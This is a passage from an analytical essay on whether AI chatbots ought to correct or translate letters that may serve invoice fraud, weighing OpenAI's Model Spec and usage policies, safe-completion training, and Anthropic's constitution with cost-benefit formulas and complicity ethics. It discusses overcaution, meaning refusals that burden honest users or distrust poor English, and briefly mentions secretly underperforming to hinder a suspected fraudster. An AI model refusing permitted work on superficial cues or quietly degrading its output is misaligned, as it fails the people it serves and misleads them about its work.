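It would make sense to be stricter about polishing an obvious scam than about translating it. But that wouldn't affect the payment reminder, which doesn't look like a scam.

OpenAI's ban on asking about intent is sensible for such a letter, because the fraudster and the bookkeeper would both say that the customer owes them money. The question might put off a few nervous beginner scammers, and a recorded lie could later help justify banning the user, but every honest writer would have to explain herself over a three-sentence letter. The model can still ask questions that improve the letter, such as whether the customer in Osaka is a regular one.

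### The 2026 versions

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice in 2026. The changes of 18 August listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the larger revision of 29 October, which has a new structure based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

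The rules described above are those of October 2025. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found it "philosophically and practically similar", with the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. The rules on editing and illicit intent therefore probably survive, but his general judgement doesn't confirm this for each provision.

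A new subsection on context in OpenAI's Model Spec could matter for fraud. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions. If a user said last week that he forges invoices, and the model remembers it, the model has that context when he asks for help with his reminder. OpenAI may not have meant to encourage suspicion, though. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as adapting to users without overgeneralising from what the model knows about them.

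Newsroom America also reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. For a payment reminder about chairs, with no other context, the most foreseeable consequence is that the customer pays.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of the 2025 examples on editing, since few people would object to translating a question about weed.

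OpenAI's usage policies set rules for its customers, while the Spec covers its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbids using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, separately, for illicit activities. The fraud wording is the same as in the November 2025 version of *Usage policies*, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't include fraud in its summary of changes. For the ChatGPT agent, which can act on websites, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* mentions phishing, impersonation and fake storefronts.

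The invoice fraudster therefore breaks OpenAI's terms whether or not the model can tell what he is doing. The terms don't help a model recognise him, but they give OpenAI grounds to ban him. Customers who lose access can appeal.

In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring prior approval for services that let other people use its models directly. The change may affect programs such as KT Smart Translation, the tool used in scam compounds. OpenAI exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features, and the seller of a translation program could claim that exemption. If the exemption doesn't apply, OpenAI could cut off an unapproved program without first proving fraud.

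The same policies forbid customers from using personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A chatbot that refused to correct a letter because its bad English suggested the writer was a scammer would be making a fairly similar prediction.

### Text the user already has

OpenAI gives two reasons for letting models edit text they aren't allowed to write. One is that transforming content the user already has adds very little risk. This argument works fairly well when the information itself is the hazard. Someone with a drug recipe in English can usually follow it already, so correcting its spelling adds little. The argument is weaker if the recipe is in a language the user can't read, because they need the translation to use it.

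The argument mostly fails for fraud. The forged reminder contains no dangerous information and does harm only if it persuades a clerk to pay. The fraudster already has the false story, the forged invoice and the bank account but lacks good English, so the model's polish may be what causes the harm.

The distinction between correcting a text's form and improving its substance also fails for forged letters. A model can fix the spelling in a drug recipe without making the recipe work better, but fixing the spelling in a forged letter may well make it more effective, because the letter has to look as if a competent supplier wrote it.

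How much this matters depends on the fluency uplift, which nobody has measured. If polishing raises the number of companies that pay from four to eight, as in the invented example of 500 reminders, the added risk clearly isn't minimal. If the clerk looks only at the sender's address and the amount due, the added risk may be close to zero.

OpenAI's argument is much stronger in the case of the woman in Osaka who wants to understand a suspicious message, because the scammer has already written and sent it.

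### Other tools and marginal risk

OpenAI's other reason is that many tools without advanced AI can already translate, format and check spelling. Unlike the argument about content the user already has, this reason applies to fraud, but only to the extent that those tools are as good as a chatbot. They nearly are for short notices in major languages, but a chatbot probably adds more in less widely spoken languages and long conversations. A spell-checker would probably catch "payed" in the reminder, but it might miss the errors in "Please you make the transfer until Friday".

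Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a more careful way to make such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about models that anyone can download, and wanted to know how much risk these add to what criminals can already do with other technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
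2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues use spear phishing as an example. Criminals sent tailored emails before language models existed, and spam filters already catch some of them, so showing that a model can write such an email doesn't establish marginal risk. In one study they assess, Julian Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's models wrote emails to more than 600 British members of parliament for a fraction of a cent each. Hazell didn't send the emails, so the study doesn't show how many more people would fall for spear phishing if criminals used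 models. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that for several kinds of misuse, existing research isn't enough to characterise the marginal risk.

The framework can also be applied to the payment reminder:

| Step | Correcting a forged payment reminder |
|---|---|
| Threat | A petty fraudster who writes poor English and can forge an invoice |
| Existing risk | Invoice fraud was common before chatbots, and translation software was available |
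| Existing defences | Spam filters, and clerks who phone the supplier |
| Marginal risk | Probably small for short notices in major languages, but unmeasured |
| Ease of defence | Phoning a known number works equally well against clumsy and polished letters |
| Assumptions | Other tools stay available, and the fraudster is willing to use them |

The ease of defence is the most reassuring part, because companies would only need to use an existing precaution more often. This offers little reassurance to a small business whose only clerk doesn't know about the precaution.

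The result also depends on whether one AI company refuses or all of them do. In the example of 500 reminders, one AI company's refusal saves nobody if another's model will help the fraudster. If every AI company refused and he couldn't run a model himself, he would have to use translation software instead, and one fewer company would be defrauded. But honest users would lose the same help too, so preventing that one fraud wouldn't by itself make a joint refusal proportionate.

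### When the user states a harmful purpose

OpenAI says a model should refuse to calculate the volume of a bomb. Marginal risk can't explain this rule, because the formula is in school textbooks and refusing prevents almost nothing. OpenAI even counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb but then gives the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size. It reasons that helping someone who has indicated an illicit purpose would be an "implicit endorsement" of the crime.

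Refusing when users state their intent to defraud stops only those who admit it. After a refusal, a man who wants to pass for a supplier can open a new conversation, leave out his intent and get his reminder corrected. Some real scammers are surprisingly candid, such as the group that asked ChatGPT for a record of its victims and the sums it hoped to extract from each. A refusal may make them rephrase their requests or use another tool, but it seems unlikely to prevent many losses.

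The rule is easier to defend as a refusal to take part. A translator who turns down a forged invoice may not save the victim, but she is still responsible for what she does herself. A model may not be morally responsible in that sense, but OpenAI is, because it sells the service and decides how the model responds to a user's confession.

This kind of refusal also places little burden on honest users, because the bookkeeper has no reason to claim that she is impersonating a supplier. The model could still wrongly refuse when a novelist pastes in a swindler's confession or a company trainer describes a fake invoice for a staff exercise. It has to distinguish the user's own purpose from one described in the text.

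A more serious drawback is that fraudsters learn from refusals to hide their purpose, which deprives investigators of candid requests, some of their best evidence. OpenAI could reduce this problem by refusing requests that clearly state fraudulent intent and also reviewing the accounts that sent them. Even if a fraudster then became more careful, OpenAI would already have noticed the account.

Hints are harder to handle. OpenAI tells models to refuse when users "indicate" illicit intent, which could include more than an outright confession. A user might paste in a supplier's emails and ask the model to make his own reminder indistinguishable from them. This isn't an admission of fraud, but it is more suspicious than bad grammar. Still, he could be a new employee of the supplier trying to match its style.

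Under OpenAI's guidance on suicide, a model should respond supportively if context strongly suggests a danger the user hasn't stated. The rule on illicit behaviour is less explicit about hints and has no equivalent sentence. The difference is reasonable, because offering support to someone who doesn't need it usually does less harm than treating an honest person as a criminal.

In a March 2026 explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI said it doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI would then be judging moral questions "at a very broad level". This is a strong reason for caution when people disagree about what is right. It is a weaker argument against refusing fraudsters, since almost everyone agrees that forging invoices is wrong. The difficulty with the payment reminder is finding out which users are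 forging invoices.

### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method that relies less on guessing users' intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its answer is safe. The company had previously trained models mainly to comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, which works badly when users disguise their purpose or when a question has both good and bad uses.

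Part of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Each answer gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness, which are then multiplied:

> reward = safety × helpfulness

A dangerous answer gets little or no reward, however useful it is. A blunt refusal also gets little, because it is safe but not very helpful. The model gets the most reward by being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, perhaps by giving general information without the dangerous details, or by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The researchers found that this made GPT-5 more helpful overall and safer on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

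The method suits a question about igniting fireworks, one of OpenAI's examples. An exact calculation could help someone build a bomb, while general safety advice would help an honest hobbyist much more than it would help a bomber. The model can give that advice without knowing which of them is asking.

It can't do the same with the payment reminder, because the corrected letter is harmless in itself. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the training would work like this:

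| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A polite refusal that suggests another tool | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The scores are the same for the bookkeeper and the fraudster, so training teaches the model to correct the letter for both. The grader could give the fraudster's letter a lower safety score only with evidence that the invoice was forged or the sender was false, which the text doesn't contain.

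The letter also has no dangerous detail to leave out. The model could correct "payed" and leave the other mistakes, but that would make the letter worse for both users. It could also add a sentence inviting the customer to confirm the bank details by phoning a number already on file. The bookkeeper might welcome this addition, but the fraudster would delete it, whereas a bomb-maker can't as easily restore a calculation that the model has withheld.

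Judging the output is more useful when the fraud is visible in the text. If a user asks for a complete message in which a bank demands passwords, the model can explain the warning signs of such messages instead of writing one.

OpenAI's editing exception covers only information, so a model may not carry out a forbidden action just because the user supplied the text. If the fraudster asks an AI agent to send the reminder as well as correct it, the agent may also have even more evidence of fraud. It would need the recipient's address and the attachment to send the email, and it might detect that the name on the invoice doesn't match the account it is sending from.

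## Anthropic's test of a thousand senders

A model that can't tell the bookkeeper from the fraudster has to treat them alike, but it can choose the response that works best across everyone who might send that payment reminder. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) suggest that Anthropic's model Claude do this by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them.

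The constitution describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It dates from 21 January 2026 and seems to be the current version. The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), still called it the new constitution after an update in October.

### One policy for everyone who asks

In one of the constitution's examples, 1,000 users ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or worried about safety. The answer is easy to find and useful to know, so Claude should probably explain which chemicals not to mix. It should be more hesitant if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

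Claude's answers are therefore more like policies than individual choices. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people. Claude can grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the answer lets them do little damage or helps the honest senders a great deal.

Askell and colleagues list several factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves:

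- Probability: how likely the help is to cause any harm, given the plausible reasons for the request.
- Counterfactual impact: how much Claude's help changes, which may be little if the same information is freely available.
- Severity: how bad the harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it.
- Breadth: how many people it affects.
- Closeness to the harm: whether Claude causes it directly or helps a person who then causes it.

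Most of these factors favour correcting the payment reminder. Few senders are fraudsters, other tools could often do the same job, and the loss is rarely catastrophic. Claude is also one step removed from the harm, and Askell and colleagues consider a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. Breadth is the exception, because a fraudster can send one corrected letter to 500 companies.

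The constitution also says Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as "automatically safe". A refusal can leave someone without useful information or help with legitimate business. Anthropic has a commercial reason to take this view, because it earns money when people find Claude useful, but refusals do harm honest writers.

Anthropic's list of signs of overcaution includes assuming bad intent unnecessarily and judging a request harmful because of superficial features, such as bad grammar in a payment reminder. Claude also shouldn't secretly do a worse job, so if it left mistakes in place to hinder a possible fraudster, it would have to tell the user it was holding back.

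Askell and colleagues add that Claude needn't act as if it is the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. Email filters, the clerk and the bank can also stop invoice fraud. But the argument depends on how well these other safeguards work, and a bank could approve a transfer because it assumes that the clerk has already checked the invoice.

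### A rule for refusing

Askell and colleagues give no formula for combining the factors. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and an article excerpted in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards. A simple formula is still useful, because it shows which facts matter most:

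> refuse when p × D > (1 − p) × B

- p is the share of people sending this message who are fraudsters.
- D is the extra money victims lose, per fraudster, compared with what they would lose if he used the next best tool.
- B is what a refusal costs an honest user.

The left side is the average loss that a refusal prevents, and the right side is the average harm it does to honest users. D combines counterfactual impact, severity and breadth. It also accounts for other safeguards, such as a clerk phoning the supplier, that reduce the fraudster's gain. The formula leaves out how close the AI is to the harm.

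Suppose one sender in 10,000 is a fraudster, D is $20 and B is $0.50. These numbers are invented. D would be $20 if one fraudster in a hundred gained one extra payment of $2,000, and $0.50 is two minutes' pay at $15 an hour.

If 10,000 people send the bare reminder, refusing all of them saves victims $20 and costs the 9,999 honest senders about $5,000, roughly 250 times as much. Refusing would be better only if more than about 2.4% of senders were fraudsters, or one for every 40 honest senders.

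### Faulty English and fake bank notices

How much a warning sign raises p depends on how much more common it is among fraudsters than among honest senders. To raise p from 1 in 10,000 to 2.4%, a sign would have to be about 250 times as common among fraudsters.

Faulty English falls far short of that. If it is twice as common among fraudsters as among honest senders, it doubles p to about 1 in 5,000, and helping still comes out ahead by about 125 to 1. The difference is unlikely to be much larger, because honest people also usually ask for corrections when they have made mistakes. If 40% of honest requests contained errors, errors could be at most 2.5 times as common in fraudsters' requests, even if every one of those contained them. Errors are more informative for an accounts clerk, who also receives letters from many people who write well or have already had their English corrected.

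A text that poses as a named bank and asks for passwords is much stronger evidence of fraud. Suppose such texts make up 5% of fraudsters' requests and 0.001% of honest ones, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. Of a billion requests, 100,000 would come from fraudsters, and 5,000 of those would contain such a text. About 10,000 honest requests would also contain one, from people such as staff trainers, novelists and recipients of the scam. Fraudsters would make up about a third of the people sending such texts, and the case for refusing would outweigh the case for helping by 20 to 1.

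That calculation treats everyone who pastes in a fake bank notice alike, but some want to send it and others want to understand it. The 15,000 requests might divide like this:

| Request | Fraudsters | Honest users | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the notice | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |
| Translate the notice | 2,500 | 9,500 | 21% |

Refusing to polish the notice would prevent $50,000 in losses and cost honest users $250. Refusing to translate it would prevent the same losses but cost them $4,750. Refusing therefore seems right in both cases, but $0.50 is probably far too low an estimate of the cost to people who have received the notice. A refusal may delay a trainer by a few minutes, but it may deprive the woman in Osaka of a warning before she types in her password.

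Translating with a warning is better than refusing if it is worth more than about $5.26 to the average honest user. It would be worth that much if it saved one honest user in 190 from losing $1,000.

D may also be lower than $20, because ordinary translation software handles short notices well. If D were $1, refusing to translate would prevent $2,500 in losses but cost honest users $4,750, even if each refusal cost them only $0.50. Refusing to polish would still prevent ten times as much in losses as it cost honest users.

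The language of the request can help tell the two groups apart. The woman in Osaka will probably write to the chatbot in Japanese, while a fraudster who doesn't know Japanese will more likely use his own language. This is only a hint, since an immigrant in Osaka might also write in her own language and ask for a Japanese version to show a neighbour.

### How much the numbers matter

For the bare reminder, the answer depends heavily on D and B:

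| D | B | Refusing is better if p is above | Better policy if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.50 | No such value | Help |
| $1 | $0.50 | 33% | Help, by 5,000 to 1 |
| $20 | $5 | 20% | Help, by 2,500 to 1 |
| $20 | $0.50 | 2.4% | Help, by 250 to 1 |
| $20 | $0.05 | 0.25% | Help, by 25 to 1 |
| $2,000 | $0.50 | 0.025% | Help, by 2.5 to 1 |
| $2,000 | $0.05 | 0.0025% | Refuse, by 4 to 1 |
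| $10,000 | $0.50 | 0.005% | Refuse, by 2 to 1 |

If the fraudster can use an equally good model, D is close to zero and hardly any value of p justifies refusing. If each fraudster gained one extra $2,000 payment, as in the example of 500 reminders, D would be $2,000. At B = $0.50, helping would still be better than refusing, but only slightly.

Refusing is better if D is $2,000 and B is $0.05, but those values are unlikely to occur together because honest users and fraudsters can usually use the same other tools.

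All these numbers are guesses, and errors in them multiply, so a margin of 250 to 1 is less safe than it looks. If fraudsters were ten times as common and each gained 25 times as much, the margin would disappear.

Companies can measure some of this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, among 250,000 conversations from one week, about one in 50,000 contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Fraud is harder to measure because a bare payment reminder doesn't reveal it, whereas the text of a request that breaks election rules often shows the violation. A company could instead count how many payment reminders came from accounts it later banned for fraud. That would give a minimum for p, since some fraudsters are never caught.

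Users may also change their behaviour once they know the rule. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz discusses a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. Claude can't check whether she is a nurse, and people will discover which claims get them an answer. Mowshowitz therefore wants Claude to use a decision method that works even if users largely know what it is.

The same problem arises when someone says he needs a fake bank notice for staff training. If a model always accepted that explanation, fraudsters would soon use it and it would no longer be evidence of honesty. Askell and colleagues argue that a user who gives false context is at least partly responsible for the harm. That is reasonable, but the victim still loses the money. Helping everyone with the bare reminder avoids this problem, because nobody has to give a reason for the request.

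### Small losses and unfair refusals

Small harms add up across many users. ChatGPT may have received roughly 2.3 billion editing and translation requests a week in mid-2025. If one in 10,000 came from a fraudster, and each of those requests cost victims $20, victims would lose $4.6 million a week. Refusing all the requests would cost honest users about $1.15 billion a week, so helping would still be the better policy. But the victims' losses would be a good reason to spend money on finding fraudsters' accounts.

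Adding up dollars also counts one person losing $2,000 the same as 4,000 people losing $0.50 each, even though the $2,000 loss is worse because it may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Weighting victims' losses tenfold would reduce the margin for the bare reminder from 250:1 to 25:1, which still favours helping.

It can also seem unfair to refuse someone because of what other people do with the same text. A trainer who is refused help polishing her phishing exercise has done nothing wrong. Askell and colleagues suggest that when Claude declines a request that is almost always harmless, it should acknowledge that the user probably isn't malicious. That makes the refusal less insulting, but the trainer still doesn't get the help she asked for.

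Helping everyone also harms an innocent person, the one the fraudster deceives. Neither policy is fair to everyone, but refusing someone for what she asks is easier to defend than refusing her for how she writes. The trainer would be refused only when she worked on fake bank notices. A rule against faulty English could affect the bookkeeper every time she wrote about money, and an average cost of $0.50 per refusal doesn't reflect how often the same people would bear it.

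### When the user admits the fraud

Suppose the fraudster tells Claude that he wants to pass for a company's supplier. Then p is close to 1, so refusing does almost no harm to honest users. But if translation software would serve him equally well, D is zero and refusing doesn't reduce his victims' losses. Both sides of the formula are then at or near zero, so it gives no reason to refuse him.

Most people would still think that Claude shouldn't help him, and Askell and colleagues take the same view of similar cases. They write that Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if he says he wants to kill his sister with it, even though whittling instructions are easy to find. They also write that for Claude to give step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could get them elsewhere.

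Anthropic, like OpenAI, is responsible for how its model responds to a confessed fraudster, so the case for refusing doesn't depend on whether Claude has a character. That case holds even if, as a Lawfare article argues, Anthropic's metaphor of a "good person" distorts the model's nature as much as it clarifies it. Courts also tend to treat knowing about a particular customer's crime as more serious than knowing that some customers are criminals.

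Character also matters for a practical reason. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. If Anthropic trained Claude to help confessed fraudsters whenever they could have used another tool, Claude might become less careful about victims in cases where its help did matter. Training it to distrust bad English might make it more suspicious of second-language writers in other conversations. The constitution doesn't apply the idea to fraud, so both effects are speculative.

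Someone who thinks that helping a fraudster is wrong in itself could add an amount, W, to D. When p is almost 1, even a W of one cent can justify refusing. For the bare reminder, with p at 1 in 10,000, W would have to be almost $5,000 to justify refusing everyone. W should probably be much lower than that, because unknowingly correcting a fraudster's letter is far less objectionable than helping someone who has admitted what he is doing.

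### If someone else would help

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) begins with the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who thought that a courageous person should refuse to take part in a lie even if it came to dominate the world anyway. Gardner argues that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without causally contributing to it, and that an accomplice contributes by affecting what the main wrongdoer does.

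This could mean that Anthropic isn't complicit if the fraudster would have succeeded without Claude, but that depends on what counts as a contribution. A getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if another driver was ready to take his place. Similarly, if a clerk pays after reading a letter Claude corrected, Claude's words contributed to the fraud, even if another model's would have worked equally well.

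Gardner also considers whether people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. In his example, kidnappers threaten to torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one. If wrongs count equally no matter who commits them, the captive should torture the one person to prevent the torture of the hundred.

Gardner leans towards counting all wrongs equally, but he points out that people are usually better placed to prevent their own. Stepping in to stop someone else's wrong also typically has more downsides and achieves less than refusing to enable it. This supports refusing the confessed fraudster, which has almost no downside. It gives much less support to treating every letter about money as suspicious in order to catch a fraudster who hasn't confessed.

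The excuse that someone else would do it is common outside philosophy too. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, making this argument about arms sales in 2002. It replies that even moral theories that judge actions by their consequences can't justify this excuse. That seems too strong, because refusing doesn't help the victims if a replacement is certain to do exactly the same thing.

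Often the replacement isn't certain or wouldn't do the same thing. Another arms dealer may charge more or deliver later. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) discusses this question for jobs. What someone changes by taking a job depends on what the person hired in their place would have done. By the same reasoning, a chatbot probably changes more by helping with weeks of conversation than by correcting a short reminder.

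The excuse also leads to a strange result if two companies use it. Suppose only two models write good Icelandic, and each company serves a known fraudster because the other would. The fraud would be stopped if both companies refused, but not if only one did. If the excuse cleared both, neither would be responsible for giving him help he needed. A company can avoid this by refusing him whatever its competitor does.

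The choice is harder if the replacement would be worse. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George can take a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes, or leave it to someone who would do it more enthusiastically. Similarly, a fraudster who loses access to ChatGPT may switch to a dark-web model whose seller will never investigate him. OpenAI might therefore do less harm by serving him for a few more days while it traces his accounts, as long as it sets a short deadline and tells the police and any bank involved what it finds.
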